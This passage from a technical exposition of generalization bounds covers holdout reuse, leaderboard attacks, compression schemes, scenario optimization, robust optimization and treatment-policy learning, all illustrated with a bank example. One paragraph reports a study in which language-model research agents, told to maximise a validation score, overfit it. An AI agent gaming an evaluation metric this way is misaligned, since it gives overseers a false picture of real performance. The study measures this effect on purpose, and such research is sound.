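One disadvantage of testing on held-out records is that the bank cannot train on them. Holding back fewer leaves more for training but loosens the upper limit on the rule's error rate. With 20 errors in 1,000 held-out records, the limit (one-sided, at 95%) is 2.9%, compared with 2.25% for 200 errors in 10,000. Another disadvantage is that a test result certifies the chosen rule but does not provide a learning guarantee. If the rule errs on 30% of the held-out records, the bank learns that the rule is bad, but not whether the class contains a better one or how to find it.

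### Choosing among finalists

Now suppose the officer submits 1,000 rules, and the bank tests them all on the same 10,000 records and adopts the best. The rules were all fixed before the test, so the union bound applies, and Hoeffding's margin rises from 0.0136 to 0.023. The table gives the limits on the true risk if the adopted rule errs on 2% of the test records.

| Method | One rule | Best of 1,000 |
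|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.6% to 3.4% | 0% to 4.3% |
| Exact binomial | 1.7% to 2.3% | 1.5% to 2.6% |

The bank could instead choose the winner on 5,000 of the records and certify it on the other 5,000. Hoeffding's margin is then 0.019, which is smaller than 0.023 even though it is based on half as many records. At δ = 0.05, this split gives the narrower margin whenever there are more than 40 finalists, but it leaves the bank fewer records for choosing the winner.

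### A test set used again and again

In practice, developers test a rule, look at its score, change the rule and test it again on the same records. The later rules depend on those records, so they can't be treated as fixed in advance.

In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack that makes a rule look much better on test records than it is. In the bank's case, an employee submits 1,000 rules that accept or reject applicants by coin toss. Each errs on about half of the 10,000 test records, give or take half a percentage point. The employee reverses every rule that did worse than 50% and combines all 1,000 by majority vote. Each rule is now right on slightly more than half of the test records, by 0.4 points on average, and the vote accumulates these small advantages. The majority errs on only about 40% of the test records but still on 50% of new applicants. This ten-point gap is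 far larger than the 2.3-point margin for 1,000 rules.

The union bound still holds for the 1,000 listed rules, but the final rule is not one of them. It is one of 2<sup>1000</sup> possible votes, depending on which rules the employee reverses, and a union bound over all of those gives a margin of 0.19. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, state the general principle that if the final rule depends on the test records only through a message, and the set of possible messages was fixed in advance, the union bound has to cover one rule per possible message. In the attack, the message is 1,000 bits long, with one bit per rule to record whether the employee reverses it.

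The remedies all limit what the scores reveal. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed adding noise to them in 2015. In the coin-toss attack, the useful part of each score is half a point, so noise with a standard deviation of three points would cut the final gap from ten points to less than two. Their *reusable holdout* also returns a rule's training error unless the test error is clearly different. With noisy answers, the number of test records needed to answer k adaptive questions at a fixed accuracy grows like √k, whereas for k rules fixed in advance it grows like ln k. Increasing k from a thousand to a million multiplies √k by about 32 but only doubles ln k.

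Blum and Hardt's own remedy, the *Ladder*, restores the ln k dependence by revealing less information. The leaderboard announces a new score only if it beats the previous best by at least a fixed step η. The 1,000 coin-tossers would then set very few records, and the employee would learn almost nothing about the rest. Since an error rate can fall by η at most 1/η times, the number of possible histories grows only as a power of k, and its logarithm is proportional to ln k.

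Bertran and colleagues reduce the answer to one bit, "improved" or "not improved". The seventh record-holder among 50 submissions then depends on the test set only through the positions of the records so far. The first submission always counts as a record, so there are at most

$$\binom{49}{6}\approx 14\text{ million}$$

possibilities. With 5,000 test records and a total failure probability of 0.05 divided among seven records, the margin is 2.4 points for the first record-holder and 4.7 for the seventh.

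### How much overfitting do real leaderboards show?

Machine-learning researchers have compared models on the same public test sets for years, and the evidence mostly suggests that this reuse has not caused the heavy overfitting the theory would lead one to expect. When researchers built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of the drop to differences between the old and new images, which no bound in this field covers, rather than to reuse. A study of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions likewise found little severe overfitting.

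One possible explanation is that successful models have short descriptions. Bertran and colleagues tested this with research agents, programs that use a language model to write and run their own experiments. An explorer agent searched for good models using a validation set. A fresh agent then tried to reproduce the result from the training data and a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), without access to the validation set. Across eight datasets, 32-token prompts were largely enough. For one language model with about 30 unusual design choices, performance held up at 16 tokens but collapsed at eight.

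They also deliberately produced overfitting by giving explorers the validation data and telling them to maximise the score above all else. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data. These gains disappeared when a fresh agent worked from the short prompt, as one would expect if they came from details of the validation set that do not fit into a few words.

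However, the prompt length gives a weak certificate. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token prompt and 5,000 validation records, the union bound over all possible prompts gives a margin of about 0.20. Most of those prompts are gibberish that no agent would write, so the true description is probably far shorter than the one used in the bound, but nobody has yet constructed a suitable prior over prompts.

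The Ladder's protection also depends on using a single ranking. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, study leaderboards that score models on several criteria and let users choose the weights. Suppose the bank scores rules on two kinds of loss, and the first rule gets 0.1 and 0.9. A second rule with 0.4 and 0.4 is the new best if the criteria count equally, and a third with 0.9 and 0.1 is the new best if only the second criterion counts. All three rules set records, so each reveals something about the test set. Allouah and Duchi prove that the required test set size still grows like ln k for a fixed number of criteria, but grows like √k once the number of criteria reaches a multiple of ln k.

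They then attacked four collections of language-model benchmarks with a variant of the voting trick. Each submission was a random rule for sending every question to one of two language models. When the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score, the final vote ranked first on the reused test data but not on held-out data in an average of 49% of trials. When it revealed the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task, the average rose to 95%. On one benchmark, HELM Lite, the rate rose from 0.8% to 99%. The attacks used up to 32,768 submissions and were designed to cheat, so they do not measure how often honest developers run into the problem. But the results weaken the argument that developers are safe as long as they respond only to clear improvements.

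### Rebuilding a rule from a few examples

The bank can sometimes get the benefit of a test set without holding back any records. Suppose it plots applicants by income and debts and accepts those inside the smallest upright rectangle that contains every past applicant who repaid. At most four records determine this rectangle, one for each side. Those four are enough to rebuild the rule, so the other 9,996 records can act as a test set.

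To turn this into a bound, choose k positions in the sample before seeing any data, say records 3, 17, 58 and 204. The rule rebuilt from these depends on no other record. If its true risk exceeds ε, it gets the other n − k right with probability at most (1 − ε)<sup>n−k</sup>. The actual procedure picks its k records after seeing them all, so we need a union bound over every possible choice of positions:

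$$\Pr\big[\,f_S\text{ fits the other }n-k\text{ records and }R(f_S)>\varepsilon\,\big]\;\le\;\binom nk(1-\varepsilon)^{n-k}.$$

Setting the right side equal to δ and simplifying gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, for a rule that fits the other records,

$$R(f_S)\;\le\;\frac{\ln\binom nk+\ln(1/\delta)}{n-k}.$$

If the rectangle also excludes every past defaulter, its true risk is at most 0.37% with 10,000 records and δ = 0.05. The imaginary-sample proof, which uses the rectangles' VC dimension of 4, gives a weaker bound of about 1.2%, but that bound covers every rectangle that fits the records. For a rule rebuilt from 20 records, the compression bound is 1.5%. If the rule errs on some of the other records, Hoeffding's inequality can replace the factor (1 − ε)<sup>n−k</sup>, which gives a margin of 4.3 percentage points for four retained records.

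A *sample compression scheme* has two procedures. The first selects the records, and the second uses them to rebuild a rule that fits the whole sample. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced the idea in 1986. The first procedure may also pass b extra bits to the second, which adds b ln 2 to the numerator in the bound.

The compression bound depends on how the rule was chosen, not on the richness of the class, so it can work where uniform convergence fails. In the blacklist problem, any blacklisted applicant reveals the whole list, so the sensible bank's rule can be rebuilt from at most one record. The bound then guarantees a true risk of at most 5% from about 160 records, compared with 59 for the direct argument.

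### Does every learnable class compress?

Littlestone and Warmuth showed that compression implies learnability and asked whether the converse holds for yes-or-no rules. In 1995 Sally Floyd and Warmuth conjectured that a class of VC dimension d always has a scheme whose size is at most proportional to d. *Sample compression schemes for balls in structurally sparse graphs* (2026) cites their counting argument that every such class needs a scheme of size at least d/5. Littlestone and Warmuth's question stayed open for thirty years, until Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff found a scheme whose size depends only on d, though it grows exponentially with d.

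*Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) proved that on the order of d² log² d examples, plus some extra bits, are enough. A system of AI agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model found the proof without any hints about the approach, at a cost of about $344, and the researchers then simplified it. The result settles the weaker form of the conjecture, which asked for a size polynomial in d. The original, linear form is still open, as Chernikov noted later that month in *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes* (2026). Chernikov proves that the rebuilt rule can always belong to the original class if the size is allowed to be exponential.

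The scheme of Cai and colleagues uses most of its retained applicants as points, without their outcomes. These points divide the rules in the class into cells, one for each way of labelling the points. The rebuilding procedure represents each cell by the rule that comes first in an order fixed in advance. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, w points yield at most (w + 1)<sup>d</sup> representatives. The remaining retained applicants keep their outcomes, which the procedure uses to weight the representatives in a vote. It goes through these applicants one by one and reduces the weight of every representative that gets the current applicant wrong. The averaged vote fits the whole sample if some weighting of the representatives puts at most a quarter of the weight on the wrong answer for every record.

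The hard part is finding points for which such a weighting exists. The proof adds points in rounds and keeps a probability distribution over the rules in the class. Each round either completes a suitable set of points or spreads the probability more evenly over the cells, raising its entropy by more than 1/128 of a bit. The entropy is at most the logarithm of the number of cells, which is at most d log<sub>2</sub>(w + 1). Since w grows slowly, the process must stop after on the order of d log d rounds.

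With the proof's constants, the scheme for a class of VC dimension 10 may retain more than 800 billion applicants, so the bank can't use it as a certificate. Even with small constants, a size of order d² would give a weaker bound than the VC dimension does directly. The theorem links two ideas of simplicity, but the link fails for some classes with infinitely many labels. Cai and colleagues cite Pabbaraju's proof that one such class, with a DS dimension of 1, is learnable but has no compression scheme of bounded size.

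### Decisions under sampled constraints

Operations researchers and control engineers call their version of this argument the *scenario approach*. Suppose the bank splits a fund among ten assets and wants the highest floor that the fund's daily return would have met on all 1,000 recorded days. We make the optimistic assumption that the days are independent draws from one distribution. The shares add up to 1, so the bank chooses nine shares and the floor, ten numbers in all. Each recorded day adds one constraint, that the return on that day be at least the floor. The problem is *convex*, because any weighted average of two choices that satisfy the constraints also satisfies them. The *violation probability* V is the probability that a new day's return falls below the floor.

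At most ten of the 1,000 days determine the solution, and removing any other day would leave it unchanged. A new day can break the floor only if adding it to the record would have changed the solution, which makes it one of the days that determine the solution for all 1,001. There are at most ten of those, and each of the 1,001 days is equally likely to be the new one. The average violation probability is therefore at most 10/1,001, or about 1%.

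Marco Campi and Simone Garatti proved the corresponding high-probability bound in 2008. For a convex problem with d decision variables and n sampled constraints that always has exactly one optimal solution x*,

$$\Pr\big[V(x^*)>\varepsilon\big]\;\le\;\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom ni\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{n-i}.$$

The right side is the probability that fewer than d of n independent days fall in a set of probability ε. With n = 1,000 and d = 10, it equals 5% at ε = 1.57%, so the bank can be 95% confident that new days will break the floor less than 1.57% of the time. Reducing the 5% to one in a million raises the limit to only 3.2%.

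The compression bound with k = 10 and n = 1,000 gives 5.7%, because it must hold for every possible set of ten days. Campi and Garatti avoid this requirement by using the fact that the solution stays the same when the bank drops the days that did not matter. Compression schemes with the same property, called *stable*, also have sharper bounds. According to *A data-driven approach for safety quantification of non-linear stochastic systems* (2024), the theorem holds with equality for scenario problems in which exactly d constraints always matter, so no better bound is possible from n and d alone.

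The simplest such problem is to find the shortest interval that contains all the sampled values of some quantity. Its two variables are the interval's endpoints, which are the smallest and largest sampled values. With 1,000 samples, the probability that a new value falls outside the interval is at most 0.47%, at 95% confidence. If the bank finds this interval too wide, it can discard extreme values. *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints* (2020) works through a scheme that removes the smallest and largest remaining values at each stage. After four stages, the interval runs from the fifth-smallest value to the fifth-largest. The limit is then 1.57%, the same as for ten variables and no discards, so each of the eight discarded values raises the limit as much as an extra variable would.

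### Counting the days that mattered

The 2008 theorem's bound counts all ten variables, even if the solution hardly uses some of them. Suppose the best fund holds only four of the ten assets. Then, barring coincidences, only four days determine the solution. *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) calls these by their standard name, *support constraints*.

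In *Wait-and-judge scenario optimization* (2018), Campi and Garatti let the limit depend on the number s of support constraints, which the bank counts after solving the problem. For each possible s, the limit ε(s) is the value of ε between 0 and 1 that solves

$$\frac{\delta}{n+1}\sum_{m=s}^{n}\binom ms(1-\varepsilon)^{m-s}\;=\;\binom ns(1-\varepsilon)^{n-s},$$

and with probability at least 1 − δ the violation probability is at most ε(s) for the s that actually occurs.

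| Support days | Limit after counting | Limit from ten variables |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.24% | 1.57% |
| 6 | 1.56% | 1.57% |
| 10 | 2.17% | 1.57% |

The bank gets a stronger guarantee if fewer than six days mattered and a weaker one if more did, as with a prior that favours simple rules. If it had decided in advance to use only those four assets, the 2008 theorem would have given 0.77%. The bound is 1.24% instead because the bank let the data decide how many assets to hold.

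### A guarantee for every feasible choice

Campi and Garatti's theorem covers only the optimal solution. If the fund manager dislikes one of the four assets and prefers another split, with a slightly lower floor that also held on all 1,000 days, the theorem does not apply to that split. It also does not apply if the bank can buy some assets only in whole blocks, because the problem is then no longer convex.

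Lam and Li (2021), in *General Feasibility Bounds for Sample Average Approximation via Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, give a uniform bound for such cases. For each possible decision, take the set of days on which its constraint holds. If the collection of these sets has VC dimension d, then with probability at least 1 − δ every decision that satisfies all n sampled constraints has a violation probability of at most ε, provided that

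$$n\;\ge\;\frac4\varepsilon\Big(d\ln\frac{12}{\varepsilon}+\ln\frac2\delta\Big).$$

In the fund example, a split and a floor divide the possible days by a flat boundary in ten dimensions, so d is at most 11. To reach the scenario theorem's limit of 1.57%, this formula requires about 20,000 days instead of 1,000. With 1,000 days, it limits the violation probability only to about 20%. Some of this difference comes from loose constants. But the guarantee holds even if the bank's solver stops early or finds only a local optimum, and the manager may pick any split and floor that held on all the recorded days, for any reason.

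## What changes when the decision is a plan or a treatment policy?

A fund manager who picks a split also has to tell the bank what to expect from it, and any plan with a budget needs a similar forecast. The bank therefore has to use its records both to choose a decision and to predict what that decision will cost. If it chooses the decision with the lowest average cost on record and budgets for that average, the optimizer's curse makes a shortfall likely.

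Van Parys and colleagues measure this by the *out-of-sample disappointment*, the probability, over the draw of the sample, that a decision's true average cost exceeds its predicted cost. Overestimates don't count, because money left over does less harm than a shortfall. The bank can limit this probability to δ for each fixed decision, for only the decision selected because it has the lowest predicted cost, or, as in Henry Lam's work, for all decisions at once. These guarantees correspond to the fixed-rule, selected-rule and uniform bounds, respectively.

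Even for a fixed decision, the plain average over the records falls below the true cost on about half of all samples, however large they are, so the disappointment tends to ½. A useful prediction therefore has to include a margin above the average.

### A cash machine with three kinds of day

Suppose the bank loads a cash machine every morning with one, two or three boxes of notes. Each unused box costs €10 in interest and insurance, and each missing box costs €30 in lost business. Over 1,000 days, customers needed one box on 50% of days, two on 26% and three on 24%.

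*Distributionally robust optimization* predicts the cost of a decision by its worst average cost over a set of distributions close to the recorded one. Van Parys and colleagues measure closeness by relative entropy, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the PAC-Bayes bounds. If p̂ is the recorded distribution, their set contains every distribution p with

$$\sum_i \hat p_i\ln\frac{\hat p_i}{p_i}\;\le\; r.$$

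With d possible scenarios and n records, the true distribution lies outside this ball with probability at most (n + 1)<sup>d</sup>e<sup>−rn</sup>. For three scenarios and 1,000 daily records, this bound is 5% when r = 0.0237.

| Boxes loaded | Average cost on record | Worst average cost in the ball |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €22.20 | €27.70 |
| 2 | €12.20 | €14.70 |
| 3 | €12.60 | €14.30 |

The bank would load two boxes and budget €12.20 if it used the recorded averages, but three boxes and €14.30 if it used the worst cases. The worst distribution for two boxes raises the share of three-box days from 24% to 34%. Loading three boxes is less exposed to changes in the distribution because its cost varies less from day to day.

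Whenever the ball contains the true distribution, no decision can cost more than its worst case in the ball. The proof for the selected decision therefore covers all three decisions at once, along with any others the bank might add. The margin depends on the number of scenarios, not the number of decisions. With 100 scenarios, the same formula gives r = 0.69, about 29 times as large.

With only three decisions, other methods can give a smaller budget. Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound gives €13.50 for three boxes. The ball gives a larger budget mostly because of the factor (n + 1)³. In large samples, setting r to only 3/n is enough for the ball to contain the true distribution with probability close to 95%, and would give a budget of about €13.20. Lam's approach sets the radius so that the chance of covering every decision's cost tends to the chosen confidence level. Such a ball can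 be too small to contain the true distribution reliably, since it only has to cover the costs of the decisions under consideration.

### The least cautious prediction

Suppose the bank requires the disappointment to fall at least as fast as e<sup>−rn</sup>, to leading order in the exponent, whatever the true distribution. Van Parys and colleagues prove that, among all predictions that meet this requirement and depend continuously on the recorded frequencies, the worst case over the relative-entropy ball is the lowest for every recorded distribution.

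To see why, suppose someone looks at the same cash machine frequencies and predicts €14.00 for three boxes. Three boxes cost €14.30 under one distribution in the ball, which has about 60% one-box days, 23% two-box days and 17% three-box days. They still cost more than €14.00 under a distribution slightly closer to the recorded one. If that closer distribution is the true one, the probability of records like the bank's shrinks more slowly than e<sup>−rn</sup>, and the prediction is too low whenever such records occur.

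The order of the two distributions in the relative entropy determines whether the ball allows for scenarios that have not occurred. If all 1,000 days had needed one box, the ball would still contain distributions that give the other scenarios a combined probability of up to 2.3%. Many earlier methods reverse the order of p and p̂. In this case their ball would contain only the recorded distribution, which gives the other scenarios zero probability.

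The theorem assumes independent days, but one busy day at a cash machine often follows another. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Markovian Data*, Li, Sutter and Kuhn (2021) study records in which each day's scenario depends on the previous day's. They compare the frequencies of pairs of consecutive days, and the disappointment again falls like e<sup>−rn</sup> for both fixed and selected decisions. The worst case is harder to compute because the problem is no longer convex.

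### Does it help to ask about one decision only?

Guaranteeing only the decision the bank will adopt does not permit a less cautious prediction than guaranteeing every decision. Bennouna and Van Parys (2021) prove this in *Learning and Decision-Making with Data*, although they call uniform bounds "unduly restrictive" when only the adopted decision matters. They show that the best prediction for each fixed decision is also the best for the selected one. The result applies to any way of choosing that comes with a cost estimate the bank can compute.

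The answer depends on how strong a guarantee the bank demands. Let the permitted disappointment be e<sup>−a</sup>, where a may grow with n. Bennouna and Van Parys find that the best prediction changes form abruptly as the guarantee gets stronger, and they call these changes *phase transitions*.

| Growth of a | Best prediction | Does it approach the true cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster than n | Cost in the worst scenario | No |
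| Like rn | Worst case in a relative-entropy ball of radius r | No |
| Slower than n, but without limit | Average cost plus √(2a/n) standard deviations | Yes |

If a grows faster than n, the data are useless, and the bank budgets €20 for three boxes, the most they can cost. If a grows like rn, the ball never shrinks, so the prediction stays too high even with unlimited records. The margin vanishes only if a grows more slowly than that. For a disappointment probability of 1 in 1,000, the formula in the last row gives €13.50 for two boxes and €13.60 for three, so the bank goes back to loading two. These figures ignore a correction that the finite-sample version of the theorem requires. Here the correction adds about €1.90, more than the margin.

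Despite this result, selection still matters at ordinary failure probabilities. For the vendor's 1,000 rules, the union bound widens Hoeffding's one-sided margin by 82% at δ = 0.05, but only 3% at δ = e<sup>−100</sup>. Bennouna and Van Parys let the failure probability shrink to zero while the number of scenarios stays fixed, so the effect of selection disappears from their comparison.

### Wasserstein balls

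Relative entropy does not account for how close two scenarios are, such as returns of 1.00% and 1.01%, so it suits continuous data badly. The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other. A Wasserstein ball of radius r around the recorded data therefore includes distributions in which every recorded day is slightly different.

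If the ball contains the true distribution, its worst case covers every decision, with no restriction on the class. The difficulty is the radius. Bennouna and Van Parys quote a bound for data with d dimensions in which the failure probability is at most

$$C_1\exp\!\big(-C_2\,n\,r^{\max(2,d)}\big)\qquad(r<1),$$

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. For a fixed failure probability and d > 2, the radius therefore shrinks like n<sup>−1/d</sup>. With ten assets, halving it takes 1,024 times as many days. No better rate is possible for a ball that must contain the true distribution, because the distance equals the largest gap over all 1-Lipschitz losses, which is the slow margin that covering numbers gave for that class.

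The ball can be smaller if it only has to cover the losses that the bank faces. Suppose the daily returns of the ten assets are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1%, and the bank has 1,000 days of records. Let w be the vector of portfolio shares. The worst case over a ball of radius r adds exactly r‖w‖ to the recorded average loss. With probability 95%, the vector of recorded average returns lies within 0.14% of the true one, so with r = 0.14% the worst case is at least the true average loss for every split at once. A ball that contains the true distribution would need a radius of more than 1.5%, because a new day is on average further than that from the nearest recorded one.

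In 2020 Rui Gao extended this argument to much wider families of losses and reached a radius r of order 1/√n. Taking the worst case over a small ball of this radius adds roughly r times a measure of how steeply the loss varies, and this added amount can exceed the sampling error even if the true distribution lies outside the ball. Gao's bounds left small remainder terms. Waïss Azizian, Franck Iutzeler and Jérôme Malick removed them in 2023 for bounded data and families of losses with a finite entropy integral, under some further regularity conditions. In a 2025 paper, Tam Le and Malick dropped several conditions that were hard to check and included losses with kinks, such as those of many neural networks.

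The rate in these results no longer slows as the number of dimensions grows, but the results require a limited family of losses. Without that limit, some loss could vary in just the places where the sample has no points, and a radius of 1/√n would be too small for it.

### Who should get the treatment?

The bank knew how every lending rule would have done on its records, because it had lent to all the applicants. With treatments, it sees each person's outcome only under the treatment they received. Suppose it offered debt advice to a random half of 10,000 borrowers in arrears and recorded who repaid. It never learns whether an advised borrower would have repaid without advice.

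A *treatment policy* uses recorded facts to decide whether to advise each borrower, and its *value* is the share who would repay under it. The bank can estimate this value by *inverse propensity weighting*. A borrower whose actual treatment matches the policy gets a score equal to their outcome divided by the probability of that treatment, and every other borrower scores 0. Here that probability is 1/2, so a matching borrower who repaid scores 2. The average score over all 10,000 borrowers equals the policy's value in expectation. If the bank had advised only 5% of borrowers, some scores would be 20, and the estimate would be far noisier for policies that advise many people.

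*Policy learning* picks the policy with the highest estimated value from a class. Its *regret* is the excess risk under another name, the best value in the class minus the value of the chosen policy. The three-line proof for ERM carries over. For outcomes between 0 and 1, Toru Kitagawa and Aleksey Tetenov proved in 2018 that the average regret is at most of order

$$\frac1\kappa\sqrt{\frac dn},$$

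where d is the VC dimension of the class and κ is the smallest probability with which any borrower could have received either treatment.

The bound is tighter for smaller policy classes. Suppose the bank has 20 yes-or-no facts about each borrower and uses a decision tree that checks at most two of them for each borrower. There are at most 128,000 such trees, so the union bound gives a margin of 5.6 percentage points at δ = 0.05. For trees that check up to five facts per borrower, the margin is 15 points. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, give practical reasons for the same restriction, namely that people can understand and apply a scorecard or a shallow tree, and that such a policy can respect operational limits. The restriction applies only to the policy, so the effect of advice can depend on the facts in any way.

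The 1/√n rate describes the hardest distribution for each sample size. In these distributions, the difference between the options shrinks as records accumulate, as it did with the repayment rates of 51% and 49%. If advice has a fixed effect of 10 points, a bank with 10,000 borrowers will almost never choose wrongly between advising everybody and advising nobody. In *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments*, Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis (2026) prove in a more general setting that, for every fixed distribution, regret falls faster than the worst-case rate.

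Their setting includes experiments that offer some treatments less often as evidence accumulates. If the probability of offering a treatment to the t-th person can fall as low as t<sup>−α</sup>, the worst-case regret after n people is of order n<sup>−(1−α)/2</sup>. With 10,000 people, and ignoring constants, the regret is 1% for α = 0 and 10% for α = ½.

### Choosing by the lower confidence limit

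The factor 1/κ loosens the bound when any one treatment has been tested on few borrowers, even if that treatment is no good. Suppose the bank has tried a standard letter on 2,000 borrowers and 100 new letters on 20 borrowers each. The true repayment rate is 60% for the standard letter and 50% for each new one. With probability 0.88, at least one new letter shows 15 or more repayments out of 20. If the bank picks the letter with the highest recorded rate, it almost certainly switches to a worse one.

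*Pessimism* means choosing the policy with the highest lower confidence limit. Let V(π) be the true value of policy π and V̂(π) its estimated value, and let b(π) be a margin that can differ between policies. If the margins hold for all policies at once and π* is the best policy in the class, the pessimistic choice π̂ satisfies

$$
\begin{aligned}
V(\hat\pi)&\ge \hat V(\hat\pi)-b(\hat\pi)\\
&\ge \hat V(\pi^*)-b(\pi^*)\\
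&\ge V(\pi^*)-2b(\pi^*).
\end{aligned}
$$

The regret is at most 2b(π*), however uncertain the values of the other policies are. If the bank maximises V̂ instead, the same argument bounds the regret by b(π*) + b(π̂), and π̂ may well be the policy with the widest margin.

With a union bound over the 101 letters, the margin is 4.4 points for the standard letter and 44 for each new one. If the standard letter's observed repayment rate is 60%, its lower limit is 55.6%. A new letter's lower limit can exceed that only if all 20 of its borrowers repay, so the bank keeps the standard letter. Ying Jin and colleagues proved a result of this kind for inverse propensity weighting in 2022. Their regret bound depends on the complexity of the class and on how well the data cover the best policy, but not on how well they cover the other policies.

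Pessimism still needs a guarantee with "for every" inside the probability, because the first line of the proof applies the margin to a policy chosen from the data. It also needs rule-specific bounds to make a difference, since with one common margin the pessimistic choice would be the same as the ordinary one. The drawback is that if one of the new letters had a true rate of 90%, the bank would probably miss it, and the regret bound of 87 points would guarantee little.

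### When the records mislead

All these margins assume the bank knows the probabilities with which it assigned treatments. When the records come from ordinary business, staff may have offered advice to the borrowers they thought most likely to benefit, for reasons they never wrote down. If so, the estimate is biased, and more records make it more precise without removing the bias.

Kallus and Zhou describe an observational study that suggested hormone replacement therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%. In the parallel randomised trial, investigators had to stop the therapy early because heart disease had become dangerously more common among the women receiving it.

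Kallus and Zhou address this by assuming a limit on how far hidden factors could have shifted the odds of treatment. If half of similar borrowers received advice and hidden factors at most doubled or halved the odds, each borrower's true probability of receiving it was between 1/3 and 2/3. The weights then lie between 1.5 and 3 instead of all being 2. The learner picks the policy with the best worst-case improvement over a baseline, such as current practice, and keeps the baseline if the data support no improvement. The proof combines a uniform bound over a restricted class of policies with one over all the permitted weights. More records reduce sampling error but don't narrow the range of weights, which the bank has to choose by judgement.

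### What is the best policy worth?

Before paying for a personalised scheme, the bank may want a confidence interval for the value it would add over current practice. Whitehouse and colleagues note that if one policy is clearly best, the bank can use all its records both to choose the policy and to estimate its value. The usual normal interval is then valid in large samples of independent records, provided the class of policies is not too rich, because the choice almost never changes from sample to sample.

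This fails when several policies tie. Suppose advice makes no difference to anyone and current practice is to advise nobody. The true improvement is zero, but the estimated improvement is the larger of zero and a noisy estimate of the advice's effect. It is never negative, and on average it is too high by 0.4 standard errors. Ties are plausible, since some groups may not respond to a treatment.

Whitehouse and colleagues work through the records in order, choosing a policy from the first t people, evaluating it on person t + 1 and repeating this for every t. Each policy is evaluated on a record that wasn't used to choose it, so selection causes no upward bias. The early policies are worse than the best one, which pulls the estimate down. But for each fixed distribution, regret falls faster than the interval narrows, so this error becomes small compared with the interval's width. The guarantee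 is for large samples and requires a policy class of finite complexity.

They applied the method to an experiment on job assistance for refugees in Jordan. Their estimates were generally more cautious than those of the original Bayesian analysis, which had assumed a single best policy, but still showed a benefit from personalisation among Syrian refugees.

### Many small decisions with few records each

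Setting records aside is a serious loss when there are only a few for each decision. Gupta, Huang and Rusmevichientong (2021) give an example in *Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization*, restated here for the bank. The bank is considering longer opening hours at 100 branches. Longer hours would add €1,000 a month at 14 branches and lose €1,000 a month at the other 86. The bank tries them at every branch for three months and keeps them wherever the average measured gain is positive. The monthly noise has variance 2 when gains are measured in thousands of euros.

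| Estimate of the total monthly gain | Thousands of euros |
|---|---|
| Average on the trial data | 18.36 |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | −1.86 |
| Gupta and colleagues' correction | 2.95 |
| True value | 2.97 |

Cross-validation chooses branches using two months of data and tests the choice on the third. The true value of a choice based on two months is −1.87, so cross-validation estimates that value accurately, but the bank will choose using all three months. With so little data, including the third month makes the difference between a profit and a loss.

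The correction of Gupta and colleagues uses all three months and subtracts an estimate of the optimism. Let Z<sub>j</sub> be the recorded average gain at branch j and ξ<sub>j</sub> the error in it, and let x<sub>j</sub> be 1 if the bank keeps the longer hours there and 0 otherwise. The optimism is the sum of ξ<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub>. If we magnified the error at one branch by 1%, the best total on the trial data would rise by about 1% of ξ<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub>, because a small change seldom alters the decision. The bank doesn't know the errors, but if they are normal with a known variance, adding a little fresh random noise to Z<sub>j</sub> gives it the same distribution as magnifying the error would. The bank can simulate this noise, record the average rise in the best total and divide by 0.01. In the example this gives about 0.154 per branch, or 15.4 in total, which is the difference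 between 18.36 and 2.97.

The method applies whenever the objective is linear in the unknown quantities, even if the set of permitted plans is complicated. A smaller magnification reduces the bias but makes the estimate more variable. The variance also depends on how stable the plan is. If new data for one branch would change the plan at many others, the errors in the correction may not average out. In a case study of emergency dispatch based on cardiac arrests in Ontario, the correction's bias vanished as the problem grew, but cross-validation's did not.

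So far, this corrects the estimate for one planning method fixed in advance. If the bank tries many methods and keeps the one with the best corrected estimate, the optimizer's curse returns. Gupta and colleagues prove uniform bounds over classes of methods, which they can do because their correction changes smoothly with a method's parameters. With m decisions, the relative error is of order m<sup>−1/3</sup> if the problem splits into separate parts once a few decisions are fixed, and m<sup>−1/4</sup> if it splits once a few constraints are removed. For 1,000 decisions, ignoring constants and logarithms, the errors are 10% and 18%. The error shrinks as the number of decisions grows, even if the bank never gets more than three months of data for each.

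The correction is zero for a rule that ignores each branch's own trial result, even if the bank used the trial data to choose the rule. If the bank decides in advance to extend hours at branches with more than 500 customers a day, zero is correct, because the trial data give an unbiased estimate of the gain. But if it picks the cutoff of 500 because that did best in the trial, the estimate is too high on average, and only the uniform bound over all cutoffs limits that error.

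## Do any of these bounds explain large neural networks?

A *neural network* is a decision rule built in layers. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple function to it. A common one, the *ReLU*, replaces negative numbers with zero. Training usually sets the weights by *stochastic gradient descent*, which takes many small steps, each meant to reduce the loss on a few records. Large networks often fit every training record and still do well on new cases, and researchers disagree about which bounds, if any, explain this.

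### Weights times depth

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest VC dimension of a ReLU network with W weights and L layers lies between

$$c\,WL\ln(W/L)\quad\text{and}\quad C\,WL\ln W$$

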